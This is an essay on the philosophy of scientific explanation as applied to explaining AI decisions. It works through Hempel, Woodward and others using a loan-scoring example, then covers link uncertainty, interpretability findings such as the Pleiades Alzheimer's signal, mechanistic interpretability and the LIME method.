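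Scriven did allow laws a smaller role. *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, Salmon's history of the debate, illustrates it with a car radiator that bursts because the owner left the car outside without antifreeze on a night when the temperature fell to 10°F (about −12°C). If somebody doubts this explanation, the owner can point out that water expands when it freezes. Hempel considered that law part of the explanation, left out because it was obvious, whereas Scriven considered the explanation complete without the law, which only justifies it. Salmon compares the law's role to that of the rules of logic, which Hempel and Oppenheim never required anyone to list, even though they required a valid deduction.

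Hempel replied to the inkwell example by pointing out that "the carpet was stained because I knocked the table" claims more than "I knocked the table, and then ink dripped on the carpet". In his view, the extra claim is that circumstances of this kind generally produce results of this kind, so anyone who says "because" tacitly claims that some law connects the two. He also denied that the caveman's explanation was certain. A caveman might assume that any opaque liquid stains any cloth, but mercury doesn't stain cloth, and ink doesn't stain specially treated fabric. If his explanation rests on that assumption, it is false too.

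Scriven had also argued that people can identify causes by trained judgement, without knowing any relevant law. Hempel agreed but thought this proved little. An experienced carpenter may judge the area of a circle very accurately without being able to define it mathematically, and the mathematics still applies. Likewise, a mechanic may find the fault in an engine without being able to state a law, but a law may still exist.

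Hempel seems right that "because" means more than that one event followed another, but the extra claim may not have to be about a law. It could be that the inkwell would have stayed upright if the knee had not hit the desk, which is a claim about this desk and this inkwell. Hempel also concedes much of what matters for the lender's purposes, since on his account a person can give an acceptable explanation without stating or even knowing the law.

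### Which omissions are harmless

Hempel did not expect people to talk in complete deductions. He compared his model to the logician's standard for a mathematical proof. Mathematicians often skip steps, and the formal standard helps others judge whether the skipped steps matter. He distinguished two ways an explanation can fall short.

An elliptical explanation leaves out things everyone takes for granted. If someone says butter melted because they put it in a hot frying pan, they leave out the laws of heat and the melting point of butter. Once a listener adds these, the result follows, so Hempel considered the omission harmless.

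A partial explanation has a more serious gap, because the result doesn't follow even after the listener adds what the speaker took for granted. Hempel's example comes from Sigmund Freud, who one September wrote "Thursday, October 20th" on a sheet of notes by mistake. Freud had few patients at the time, and one had written that she would arrive on 20 October. He explained the slip as a wish that she were already there. Even if slips made by people with a strong wish always express that wish, it follows only that Freud's slip would express his in some way. He might have written the patient's name instead. The explanation appears to account for the particular slip he made, but it covers only the broad class of slips that would express his wish.

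The lender can apply the same test to its letters. "We refused you because you missed two payments" is elliptical, but the refusal follows once the lender adds the income, debt, formula and threshold. "We refused you because you owe 10" is worse, because an applicant who knows their income, the threshold and roughly how debt lowers a score would work out 20 + 40 − 10 = 50 and expect approval. They can't fill the gap because they don't know that missed payments multiply the debt. A loan officer who has the file and the formula could fill it at once, so whether an omission is harmless depends partly on the reader.

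Completeness also depends on exactly what needs explaining. Hempel imagines a copper rod that someone heats and stretches at the same time. It gets longer. Heating is enough to explain that it got longer, and so is stretching. But to explain how much longer it got, we need both. Similarly, with an income of 40 and a debt of 10, a single missed payment brings the score down to 40, which is already too low. To explain the refusal, the lender needs to cite only that the applicant missed at least one payment. To explain why the score was exactly 30, it has to say that there were two. (People also tend to want to know why one thing happened rather than another, which narrows the answer further.)

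Some of this literature uses "partial" in a different sense. Mittelstadt and colleagues borrow the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben's distinction between full and partial explanations, which depends on how much of the causal chain behind an event, and of its necessity, an explanation covers. An everyday explanation is partial in Ruben's sense because it cites only some of the causes, but it may still be merely elliptical in Hempel's sense, like the letter about two missed payments. So a lender can give a short, everyday explanation without leaving the kind of gap that Freud left.

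### What if things had been different?

Woodward (1997) argues in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* that an explanation works by answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. His account is an alternative to the covering-law model and does not require laws.

He begins with a case that suits Hempel well, the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire. Physicists derive the strength of the field from Coulomb's law, which gives the force between electric charges. The result is

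E = λ / (2πε₀r)

where λ is the charge per unit of length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a physical constant. The derivation is a sound deduction from a law. But for Woodward it explains the field because it shows what the field depends on. If we double the charge, the field doubles, and if we double the distance, it halves. With the same law we can work out the field if someone bends the wire into a circle. We can also see that it makes no difference whether the wire is copper or iron.

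A relationship can answer questions like these without being a law, as long as it still holds when someone changes the things it relates. Woodward calls such a relationship invariant. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" may be true, but it is not invariant, because putting a penny in the pocket does not turn it into a dime.

#### Conditions on an intervention

Only some ways of changing a factor show whether it causes an effect. When air pressure falls, barometer readings fall and storms follow, but moving the barometer's needle by hand will not cause a storm. To separate causes from things that merely occur alongside an effect, Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, requires a special kind of change, which he calls an intervention. He illustrates the conditions for an intervention with a drug trial, in which researchers test whether a drug causes recovery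 by deciding who gets it.

- The intervention must change whether the patient takes the drug, and that change must be due entirely to the intervention.
- The relationship under test must predict that this change will affect recovery. (This condition appears only in the 2000 paper.)
- The intervention must affect recovery, if at all, only through the drug. The trial breaks this condition if patients recover because they know they are in the treatment group and feel hopeful.
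- The intervention must not be correlated with other causes of recovery. The trial breaks this condition if the researchers happen to give the drug to the healthier patients.

Causes that lie on the path from the drug to recovery are an exception. If the drug works by killing bacteria, the intervention will be correlated with the death of bacteria, and this correlation is not a problem.

For the barometer, Woodward imagines someone who moves the needle high or low according to a random number generator and nails it in place. The readings then no longer depend on air pressure, so we would expect their correlation with storms to disappear. An intervention doesn't require a human, since a natural process that meets the conditions also counts.

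These conditions use the word "cause", so they can't define causation for someone who has no idea what it is. Woodward accepts this but denies that the definition is viciously circular. To test whether the drug causes recovery, researchers need to know about other causes, such as the patients' general health, but they don't need to know already whether the drug works. A referee worried that interventions might only help us find out whether one thing causes another, and that causation itself might consist of something else. Woodward replied that nobody has an independent and informative account of what that something else would be. This is a fair challenge to critics, but one of them could still meet it.

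#### The plant equation

Woodward's main example of explanation without laws is a regression equation, which statisticians fit to data to show how one quantity varies with others. Here the height of a plant depends on how much water and fertiliser it receives:

height = a₁ × water + a₂ × fertiliser + U

U stands for everything the equation leaves out. Suppose a₁ is 2 centimetres per litre, a₂ is 0.5 centimetres per gram, and U is 5 centimetres. A plant that gets 10 litres and 20 grams grows to 20 + 10 + 5 = 35 centimetres. With 3 more litres, the equation predicts 41 centimetres.

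Suppose a gardener gives such a plant the extra 3 litres, changes nothing else, and the plant grows about 6 centimetres taller. Then the equation is invariant under that change, and we can use it to explain the plant's height. Now suppose the figure of 2 centimetres per litre came from a garden where the owner gave more water to plants in sunny spots. Some of the extra growth was due to the sun, so an extra 3 litres in the shade might add only 2 centimetres. The equation would still describe the garden accurately, but it would overestimate the effect of water.

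Nobody would call this equation a law of nature. It fails if someone floods the plant or heats it to 1,000°C. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, add that it fails if the gardener pours on a lot of water on the last day of the season. Woodward thinks the equation still explains within the range where it holds, even if nobody can say exactly where that range ends. Coulomb's law breaks down too, at very small distances, so he thinks the two differ in degree.

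A defender of laws could reply that the equation is really a law with an unstated condition, "other things being equal". Woodward regards this as partly a dispute about words, but he also denies that the equation's power to explain comes from a hidden law without exceptions.

He does think some explanations are better than others. Hitchcock and Woodward call an explanation deeper if it relies on a relationship that holds under a wider range of changes. A theory of how plants grow would be deeper than the equation because it would also cover droughts and floods. But it might be less accurate about ordinary watering, so the deepest explanation is not always the best one to use.

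#### The loan model

Hitchcock and Woodward give a standard form for an explanation. It lists the actual values of some variables, adds an invariant relationship and derives the value to be explained. The loan refusal fits it exactly:

income = 40, debt = 10, missed payments = 2

score = 20 + income − debt × (1 + missed payments)

so score = 20 + 40 − 10 × 3 = 30

To answer a what-if question, an analyst changes the number of missed payments to 0 and reruns the model. The score is now 20 + 40 − 10 × 1 = 50, and the lender approves the loan. This edit meets the conditions for an intervention because nothing else changed the number of missed payments, the formula predicts a different score, the edit affects the score only through that number, and income and debt stay the same. Unlike a gardener, who cannot grow the same plant twice, an analyst can rerun the same application with one number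 changed.

It is easy to confuse the effect of the missed payments on the score with what would have happened if the applicant had kept up their payments in the only way open to them. Suppose they could have done that only by borrowing another 4. Their debt would then have been 14 and their score 20 + 40 − 14 = 46, so the lender would still have refused. This is not an intervention on missed payments, because it changes the debt too. Both answers are correct, but only the earlier one shows what the missed payments did to the score.

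A postcode might be like the barometer. If people in one district have lower incomes, the lender will refuse more of them, so the postcode will predict refusals. But the formula has no input for a postcode, so changing an applicant's postcode doesn't change the score.

Woodward's account also deals with a question that deduction alone leaves open, namely which of two facts explains the other. Hempel discusses a pendulum 100 centimetres long that takes two seconds to complete a full swing. With the law of the pendulum, we can deduce the time from the length or the length from the time. Most people would say that the length explains the time and not the reverse, but Hempel found no clear basis for this in the common-sense idea of explanation. The loan formula also allows deduction in both directions. From a score of 30, an income of 40 and a debt of 10, we can deduce that the applicant missed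 two payments, but the low score doesn't explain why they missed them. We can tell the two directions apart by considering interventions. If a clerk corrects the payment record, the score changes, but if the clerk overwrites the score with 50, the payment record stays the same.

### The argument that explanations of AI need no laws

Mittelstadt and colleagues make their case in a few sentences, which cite Woodward's 1997 paper. Set out in steps, it goes roughly like this:

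1. People who ask for explanations of AI ask about something particular: a decision, an event, a trained model or an application.
2. A full scientific explanation appeals to general relationships or scientific laws.
3. An explanation of something particular need not appeal to these. At most, it has to appeal to causal relationships between the variables in the given model.
4. So people who ask for explanations of AI want everyday explanations, either of how a trained model works in general or of how it behaved in a particular case.

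The first step is true of most requests, but not all. A researcher who asks why neural networks in general make a certain kind of mistake isn't asking about one model. Even where the first step is true, it does little to support the third. Astronomers explain eclipses with laws, though eclipses are particular events, and Hempel designed his model for particular events as well as for general regularities. So an applicant's asking about one refusal doesn't by itself show that the answer needs no law, and the support for that claim has to come from Woodward.

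Woodward supports only part of what the argument needs. He holds that an explanation needs no laws if it appeals to invariant relationships, but these are still generalisations. "With no missed payments you would have scored 50" is true because the formula holds for other inputs as well as the actual ones. If "general relationships" in the second and third steps includes the formula, an explanation of the refusal depends on a general relationship, and Woodward's paper counts against the argument.

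Hitchcock and Woodward draw a distinction that helps to repair it. A relationship can be general because it covers many different systems, as the law of gravity covers every planet, or because it covers many possible states of the same system, as the loan formula covers every application that one lender might receive. They think only the second kind of generality matters for how deep an explanation is. The third step becomes plausible if we read it as denying that explanations of AI need the first kind. This reading also fits with what Mittelstadt and colleagues allow about relationships between a model's own variables. The applicant's explanation relies on how this lender's model treats missed payments, not on how lenders' models treat them in general.

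#### General facts and particular refusals

Another mismatch is that a single refusal is a particular event, while Woodward restricts his 1997 paper to explanations of general facts, such as a regularity or an average. The 2000 paper has much the same restriction. He made the restriction to avoid some well-known difficulties with particular events. He said he believed the account would extend to such events but left that for another occasion.

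One difficulty arises when two causes are each enough to produce the result. Suppose the lender also automatically refuses anyone under 21, and the applicant is 20. If we remove the missed payments, the score rises to 50, but the lender still refuses because of age. If we instead make the applicant 21, the lender still refuses because of the score. Neither change alters the decision, so neither fact counts as a reason for the refusal under a simple what-if test, even though both were reasons. The covering-law model has less trouble here because, as with the copper rod, either fact is enough to deduce the result.

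This limits what-if explanations, and lenders with several rules will encounter it. The analyst can change both facts together or explain the result of each rule separately, and neither remedy requires a law. The standard form in Hitchcock and Woodward also applies to the particular values of a particular system, so the restriction in the earlier papers is not a problem for a single formula like the one in the loan example.

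#### What "everyday" covers

The conclusion also uses the term "everyday explanation" more broadly than its source does. Mittelstadt and colleagues take the term from Tim Miller, who studies what AI researchers can learn from the social sciences. Miller uses it for explanations of why particular facts occurred, as opposed to general scientific relationships. Mittelstadt and colleagues also apply it to explanations of how a trained model works in general. For example, "Each missed payment makes the whole debt count once more" applies to every application the model might receive. It therefore describes a general relationship, at least within the model, which Miller's contrast was supposed to exclude.

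The contrast between everyday and scientific explanations conflates three questions: whether what is being explained is particular or general, how complete the explanation is, and whether it uses a law. For the loan model, the answers vary independently.

| Explanation | What it explains | How complete it is | Does it use a law of nature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We refused you because you missed two payments." | One refusal | It cites one cause | No |
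| The formula, the threshold and the applicant's figures | One refusal | The result follows | Only if the lender's formula counts as a law |
| "Each missed payment makes the whole debt count once more." | How the model treats everyone | It describes one feature | No |
| The physics of the computer, its program and the applicant's figures | One refusal | The result follows, in far more detail | Yes |

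The contrast is also less sharp in philosophy than the argument suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, much of the literature assumes that scientific explanations are continuous with some ordinary ones. That is why Hempel treated the ordinary explanation of the inkwell as a shortened version of a scientific one and never dismissed it as irrelevant to science.

A safer conclusion is that a person can explain a decision or a whole model without citing a law of nature, and can usually leave out many of the causes. This is enough for the lender, whether or not we call the explanation "everyday".

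### Law-based explanations of neural networks

The argument shows at most that explanations of AI need not cite laws, which leaves open whether they can. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) argues that people can explain even very complex neural networks under Hempel's model and three other established accounts of scientific explanation.

Erasmus and colleagues use the example of a medical network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast tissue, from fatty to dense. Its developers trained the 18-layer network on 41,479 mammograms, and in clinical use it agreed with experts' assessments 90% of the time. To explain why it put one image in a certain category, Erasmus and colleagues would list the numbers that represent the image, the structure of the network and the weight on every connection. They would then add what they describe as a law, that the network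 assigns an image to the most probable category, and the classification would follow from these premises.

Erasmus and colleagues also argue that complexity can't make something unexplainable. Suppose a conclusion follows from a few premises, and we replace one of them with a hundred more detailed ones that jointly imply it. The conclusion still follows, and the longer deduction is harder to understand but no less an explanation. On this view, people who complain that neural networks are unexplainable mean that the available explanations are hard to understand. Erasmus and colleagues build their theory of interpretation on this point.

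It is doubtful that the rule Erasmus and colleagues use as a "law", that the model outputs the most probable category, is really a law. A programmer chose it and could have chosen another, such as labelling tissue dense whenever the probability of dense tissue exceeds 30%, in order to miss fewer cases, whereas no programmer can change how mercury expands. The rule seems much more like the loan formula. It is an invariant relationship, since the model would have output a different category if that category's probability had been highest, but it holds only as long as the developers leave it alone. Erasmus and colleagues describe their premises as "law-like", which may be loose enough to include it.

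Still, they are right that a complete deduction exists, and a strict defender of laws could extend it down to the physics of the hardware. An engineer who needs to check the network's arithmetic might want a deduction that includes every weight. A patient could do little with it, and after the ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* a European court would probably not accept it on its own. So a hospital or a lender isn't obliged to give a law-based explanation just because one is available.

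### Why some philosophers still want laws

In *Why do the Laws Explain Why?*, Lange defends the older view that laws have a special power to explain, but he disagrees with Hempel about its source. Hempel said that a law explains an event by leading us to expect it. Lange objects that expectation is a fact about us, not about why the event happened. He thinks laws explain because they make things necessary. For example, Coulomb's law explains why two positive charges at rest repel each other with a certain force by showing that, given the charges, they had to.

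Accidental facts can't make their consequences necessary. George Washington was the first President of the United States, but he didn't have to be, so whatever follows from that fact didn't have to be true either. Lange asks those who see no role for necessity in explanation why, on their view, accidental facts can't explain as well as laws do.

The question applies to the loan formula. The score of 30 followed inevitably from the formula, but the lender could have written the formula differently. On a strict reading of Lange, the formula therefore has no necessity to confer on the score, and the lender has explained nothing.

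Woodward can answer part of this by rejecting the assumption that every true generalisation is either a law or an accident. The sentence about the coins in his pocket becomes false if somebody adds a penny, whereas the plant equation still holds when the watering changes, and the loan formula still holds under any change in the applicant's figures. This is a reason to treat the formula differently from a fact about Washington, without appealing to necessity.

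Lange could ask what makes the formula survive those changes. The answer presumably involves the physical laws that make the computer behave as it does when it runs the program. If so, laws underlie the explanation after all, much as Hempel thought they did in the inkwell case. Woodward can accept that there are such laws and deny only that they give the explanation its force. The two sides have not settled that disagreement.

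Lange's argument matters less to somebody who has to write an explanation. He distinguishes what makes a fact explainable from what a person must say to explain it. He accepts that every explanation people give in practice stops somewhere, and that we can use one fact to explain another without knowing why the first is true. He also leaves aside how explanations that cite particular circumstances relate to those that cite only laws. An explanation of a loan refusal always cites particular circumstances, the applicant's figures, so his argument doesn't directly apply to it.

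Some philosophers would avoid the conflict by using "law" more broadly. Sandra Mitchell, whom Woodward discusses, calls generalisations in biology laws because of how scientists use them, even if they have exceptions. Woodward agrees with her that generalisations don't divide sharply into laws and accidents, but he prefers to reserve "law" for something stricter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is hard to choose between such positions without a better account of what a law is. The loan formula might qualify as a law in a sense as broad as Mitchell's, and the refusal letter would then depend on a law. The letter would still need to mention the missed payments but not physics.

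## Recognise when a scientist's question is about the world and not the model

An economist who studies household debt and an applicant who was refused a loan might both ask the lender why missed payments count for so much. The applicant wants to know about the lender's model, but the economist probably wants to know about borrowers, and even a perfect explanation of the model won't provide that.

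### Three requests in the same words

Suppose the lender fitted its formula to records of past loans. The economist could then be asking any of these questions:

- Why did the model give this applicant a score of 30?
- Are people who miss payments really less likely to repay, and if so, why?
- Why do models that learn from past loans come to combine debt and missed payments in this way?

An everyday explanation that cites the two missed payments settles the question about the score. Anyone with the formula can check it, and no fact about real borrowers could make it false.

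The question about borrowers needs evidence from outside the model. A lender can only find out whether people repay by lending to them. If it has always refused most people with missed payments, its repayment records contain few of them, and those few may be unusual, perhaps because a loan officer vouched for them. The formula could then overstate or understate the risk of lending to people with missed payments, even though the explanation of the applicant's score would still be correct.

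Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, sorts requests for explanation by what someone wants to explain and what they use to explain it. He divides machine learning from labelled examples into five parts: a system in the world, the data sampled from it, the function from inputs to outputs that approximates the data, the model that computes this function, and the procedure that trains the model. Someone who wants to explain the function, the model or the training seeks understanding *of* a model, while someone who uses any of these to explain the data or the system seeks understanding *with* a model. Most explanation methods use the model to explain one of its outputs, so they don't explain the system.

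Räz adds that you can't reliably tell what an explanation should draw on from what people want explained. The applicant may not care about the formula itself, but the lender still needs it to work out why the score was 30.

### Link uncertainty

The economist faces what Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, calls link uncertainty, a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is supposed to help explain.

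She introduces the idea with Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods, which he first ran with two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest empty square. This repeats until no coin moves, and the board ends up segregated, even though being in the minority isn't enough to make a coin move.

Schelling's model is completely transparent. It shows how segregation could arise from mild preferences alone, which philosophers call a how-possibly explanation. But it doesn't show that any real city became segregated that way. That would take evidence about why people actually move house, and researchers got only limited evidence, years later. If institutional racism had turned out to cause all segregation, the model would have explained none of it, however well people understood the rules.

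Sullivan's main claim is that link uncertainty limits our understanding of a phenomenon more than a model's opacity does. She supports it by comparing three neural networks that are about equally opaque.

The first model identifies melanoma from photographs of skin. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, and they decide whether to biopsy it largely by looking. The link is therefore strong, at least for white patients, whose skin appeared in most of the training images.

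Deep Patient, a network that predicts disease from medical records, has a weaker link to the diseases themselves. Researchers trained it on over 700,000 patients and tested it on 76,214, for 78 conditions. It was 15% more accurate than the alternatives, but it had trouble predicting uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. The researchers suspected that because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, knowing that a patient had been tested was of little use in predicting the disease. Sullivan infers that the network partly tracked doctors' decisions to order tests. A pattern in the records may therefore reflect how doctors behave as well as how diseases develop.

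Wang and Kosinski drew a mistaken conclusion from the third network, which they trained in 2018 to infer sexual orientation from photographs that white American users had posted on dating websites. Given five photographs each of a gay person and a straight person, it told them apart 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Wang and Kosinski took this as support for a theory that hormone exposure before birth influences both sexual orientation and facial features.

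But they also noted that many of the features the network used were cultural, such as grooming and the way people pose for a dating profile. Hormones don't determine how somebody poses for a photograph. The accuracy figures show that the two groups' photographs differed, which could be true even if the hormone theory were false. Sullivan adds that much of the existing evidence counted against the theory.

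She doesn't conclude that opacity is harmless, since we could learn very little from a network if we knew only its inputs and outputs. Explanation methods can also expose a bad link, as when a map of the important parts of an image reveals that a network distinguishes wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. They are less useful for establishing that a link is good. A map that highlights the animal rules out reliance on the snow, but it doesn't show that the network has found what makes an animal a wolf.

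### A blood signal for Alzheimer's disease

A more recent case went better because the researchers tested what the explanation suggested. In 2025, the company Prima Mente described Pleiades, a network it built to model human DNA and the chemical marks on it. According to the trade publication GEN, Pleiades has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.9 trillion tokens, which are small units of data. It can detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA that circulate in the blood.

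Goodfire, an interpretability company, examined Pleiades to learn how it did this. Its predictions turned out to depend mostly on the length of the DNA fragments. That was a finding about the model. To see whether fragment length was also informative about patients, the researchers trained a much simpler classifier that used only fragment length.

The simple classifier had an AUROC of 0.78, which means it ranks a randomly chosen person with the disease above a randomly chosen person without it 78% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* reports that the classifier also works on an independent group of people. It describes the result as the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model that people can adapt to many tasks.

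Training the simple classifier was the crucial step. Pleiades might have relied on fragment length because of a quirk in its training, in which case length alone could have been useless. More generally, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends that researchers turn what they find in a model into a precise hypothesis, then test it independently of the analysis that produced it and, if possible, of the model too.

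The evidence is preliminary. Goodfire describes its work as a pilot study, and both accounts of the result come from the company. The classifier's results also don't explain why the lengths differ. For example, if clinics stored patients' blood for longer than healthy volunteers' blood, the storage might have changed the fragments. Testing a second group of people helps rule this out only if the clinics treated that group's samples differently.

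Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks gaps like this one are the real obstacle to understanding. She argues that Sullivan overstates how much machine-learning models explain, and that they are better seen as phenomenological models, which capture real dependencies in the data without identifying what produces them. She thinks researchers lack knowledge of the causal mechanism, so she proposes the term "mechanism uncertainty".

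This describes the Alzheimer's result well. There is some evidence that fragment length is associated with the disease, but the biology that connects them is missing. It also fits the dating photographs, where the difference was real but the researchers were wrong about its cause. It fits Deep Patient less well, because a dependency in medical records may not exist in patients. So a scientist has to check that a dependency holds outside the data set as well as find out what causes it.

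Other attempts to learn about biology by looking inside a network have had mixed results. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) describes promising work on protein models but a more cautionary record for models of single cells. The reason it gives is that interpretability research interprets the model and not the world. The tool in *Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) extracts features from models trained on clinical data, matches them to coded medical concepts and then assesses whether they are useful for discovery.

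A signal also has to connect with what scientists already know. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) says a result is a discovery only if physicists can check it and relate it to earlier knowledge. If they can't relate it to earlier knowledge, they have only a list of numbers and measurements. Fragment length will be a more convincing sign of Alzheimer's if biologists can connect it to something that happens in the disease.

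### Can science rely on after-the-fact explanations?

Goodfire's analysis was an after-the-fact explanation, since Pleiades already existed when the researchers began. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that such explanations can contribute to scientific knowledge even when they are approximate.

Oh distinguishes the relationship in nature from the version of it that the model has learned and from the approximation that an explanation method produces. Critics usually ask how closely the approximation matches the model. Oh replies that scientists should care about how both relate to nature. Scientists can draw a hypothesis from the approximation, test it with experiments, and use the results to choose better methods and better places to look. Oh thinks the approximation can justify real understanding, much as simplified models do elsewhere in science, as long as scientists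 state its limits and test the hypotheses they draw from it.

The Alzheimer's case supports this. If Goodfire had been wrong about Pleiades and the network had relied mainly on something else, the simple classifier would still have scored 0.78, so the hypothesis about patients would still have had support. But if the lender tells the refused applicant that missed payments caused the refusal when the model relied on income, the explanation is false, and no later experiment on borrowers can make it true.

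Oh's paper also compares explanation methods with human experts. Studies have found that what experts look at often differs from how they say they reached a decision, yet people reasonably trust experts with a good record. The comparison is weaker than it first appears, because a good record is a reason to trust an expert's decisions but not the expert's explanations of them. Likewise, accurate predictions are a reason to trust a network's predictions, but an explanation method needs a record of its own.

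Oh cites Bilodeau and colleagues (2024), who found that many popular methods performed no better than random attribution, although methods designed for a specific task could be reliable. Oh's defence excludes methods that do no better than chance. That restriction is fair, but it means a scientist has to find out whether a method works before the defence applies. A bad method can also waste money, because a worthless hypothesis may cost as much to test in the laboratory as a good one.

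Rudin, another critic whom Oh discusses, would avoid the problem by using models that people can understand directly, at least where the stakes are high. The fragment-length classifier supports Rudin's view, because it is such a model and scientists can use it without Pleiades. But Goodfire's researchers built it because of what they had seen inside Pleiades.

*From Observation to Insight* also objects that explaining a model only after training means that what scientists know doesn't constrain the training. A network trained to predict will use any feature that helps it predict, including grooming habits and snow. Experiments can catch such mistakes afterwards, but there would be fewer to catch if training methods ruled some out from the start.

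### Correct proofs that mathematicians do not yet understand

Sullivan leaves open how her account applies to mathematics, where a link to the phenomenon may not depend on empirical evidence. Events in 2026 suggest that a correct proof can remove all doubt about a theorem and still not give mathematicians the understanding they wanted.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Its 166-page paper contained little of the explanation that mathematicians typically provide, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a joint statement, which one of them posted on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accepted that AI can solve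 major problems but objected to AI companies using those problems as a benchmark. They wrote that solving problems "is only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. After a problem is solved, mathematicians normally spend a long time presenting, discussing and simplifying the solution, ideally until there is a textbook account that students can follow.

Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agreed with much of this but not with the ranking of goals. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, while others want the reverse, and he thinks the subject has benefited from having both. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied that what counts as mathematical understanding has always changed. He expects that groups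 of mathematicians may have to interpret AI proofs together, as they already do with some very long human ones. A proof alone may therefore be enough for someone who wants to know whether a theorem is true, but someone who wants to know why it is true may still have to work that out.

### A science of neural networks

The economist might instead have been asking why models of this kind learn what they do. In that case, the networks themselves are the part of the world being studied. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) treats interpretability as a natural science with unusual objects of study. It focuses on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the internal steps by which a network computes its outputs.

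Ayonrinde and Jaburi call interpretability "The Strange Science" because researchers use experiments to study something purely mathematical. The researchers know every number in the network, can repeat any experiment exactly and can change any part. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare them to a physicist who could measure and move every atom in the universe. Yet researchers often can't say how the network performs its task, because its method came from training and nobody designed it.

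Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that a network that handles new cases well must have picked up regularities from its training data, and that its internal steps then amount to an explanation of its outputs. Researchers can try to extract this explanation, but it has to match the steps and not just the final answers. For example, "20 + income − debt − debt × missed payments" always gives the same score as the loan formula, but it would be wrong as an account of the steps. It subtracts the applicant's debt in two parts, 10 and then 20, whereas the loan formula multiplies the debt by 3 and subtracts 30 at once.

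#### Laws, mechanisms or invariant relationships

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by four properties of the explanations it seeks:

- They concern the network itself, not a larger product such as a chatbot with web search.
- They refer to things that really exist in the network, not just to useful fictions.
- They trace the causal steps from input to output without gaps.
- Evidence could prove them false.

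The explanation must trace causal steps and not merely cite a general law, so researchers are looking for mechanisms. But they find these mechanisms by intervening, and the relationships they find are invariant in Woodward's sense, meaning that they still hold when someone changes the things related.

The test for whether a network represents something illustrates this. Suppose a lender replaces its formula with a large network, and a researcher suspects that a pattern of internal activity represents missed payments. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who adapt the test from Harding, set three conditions. The researcher must be able to read the number of missed payments from the pattern. Removing that information must make the network's predictions worse. And copying in the pattern from an applicant with a clean record must make the network more likely to treat the current applicant as having a clean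 record. The researcher tests the second and third conditions by intervening on the network, and neither condition requires a law.

Researchers can't approach a network without assumptions. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the first network's internal activity into many features. Researchers who use one assume that only a few features are active at a time and that they combine by addition. If either assumption is wrong for a particular network, the features it finds may not be the ones the network uses. Researchers also have to choose how precise an explanation should be, which depends on its purpose. Guaranteeing safety takes more precision than roughly steering the network's behaviour.

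It is less clear that mechanisms can answer a question about networks in general. A complete account of one network, like the loan formula, would cover every input but only one system. Räz lists broader questions that he thinks researchers have neglected, including why networks do well on cases they haven't seen and why training finds good settings. The answers may be mathematical results that describe no particular mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition would then exclude such results, although they say that work outside it can still be useful.

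Their own project also depends on a general claim, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They conjecture that humans can understand the methods learned by networks that generalise well, and they consider the project intractable otherwise. No single mechanism could establish the principle, since the next network might work in a way nobody can follow. Researchers could gather evidence for it by training many networks on different data and checking whether understandable mechanisms keep appearing. If one such mechanism appeared across a wide range of networks, it would help to answer the economist's question about models of this kind, even if some designs lacked it and nobody would call it a law.

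## Choose an explanation method: one loan refusal explained in four ways

The refused applicant, unlike the economist, is asking about the lender's model, so an analyst can find the answer by examining the model. The analyst can read its formula, fit a simpler formula that approximates it for cases like the applicant's, divide the difference between its outputs for this applicant and an approved one among income, debt and missed payments, or search for a similar application that the lender would have approved. The loan model is small enough that all four answers can be checked by hand.

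### Reading the formula

The analyst puts the applicant's figures into the formula and multiplies out the bracket:

score = 20 + income − debt − debt × missed payments

score = 20 + 40 − 10 − 20 = 30

The applicant needed 50 points and fell 20 short. The last term also happens to be 20 points. It is there only because the applicant has both debt and missed payments, so the formula doesn't determine how many of those points belong to each. The other methods differ largely in how they treat this joint term.

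Reading the formula gives an exact explanation that holds for every applicant. But it is practical only because the model has three inputs and one interaction. Some lenders deliberately choose models this simple. The remaining methods all involve running the model on altered inputs to see how the output changes, which an analyst can still do with a larger model.

### Fitting a local approximation

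Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to a complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single case. The analyst:

1. makes many altered versions of the case;
2. runs the model on each version and records the output;
3. gives each version a weight, which is larger the closer the version is to the original;
4. picks a limited number of inputs and fits a linear formula to the weighted results.

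Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the lender's model and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of inputs g uses. L measures how badly g imitates f near the applicant:

L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

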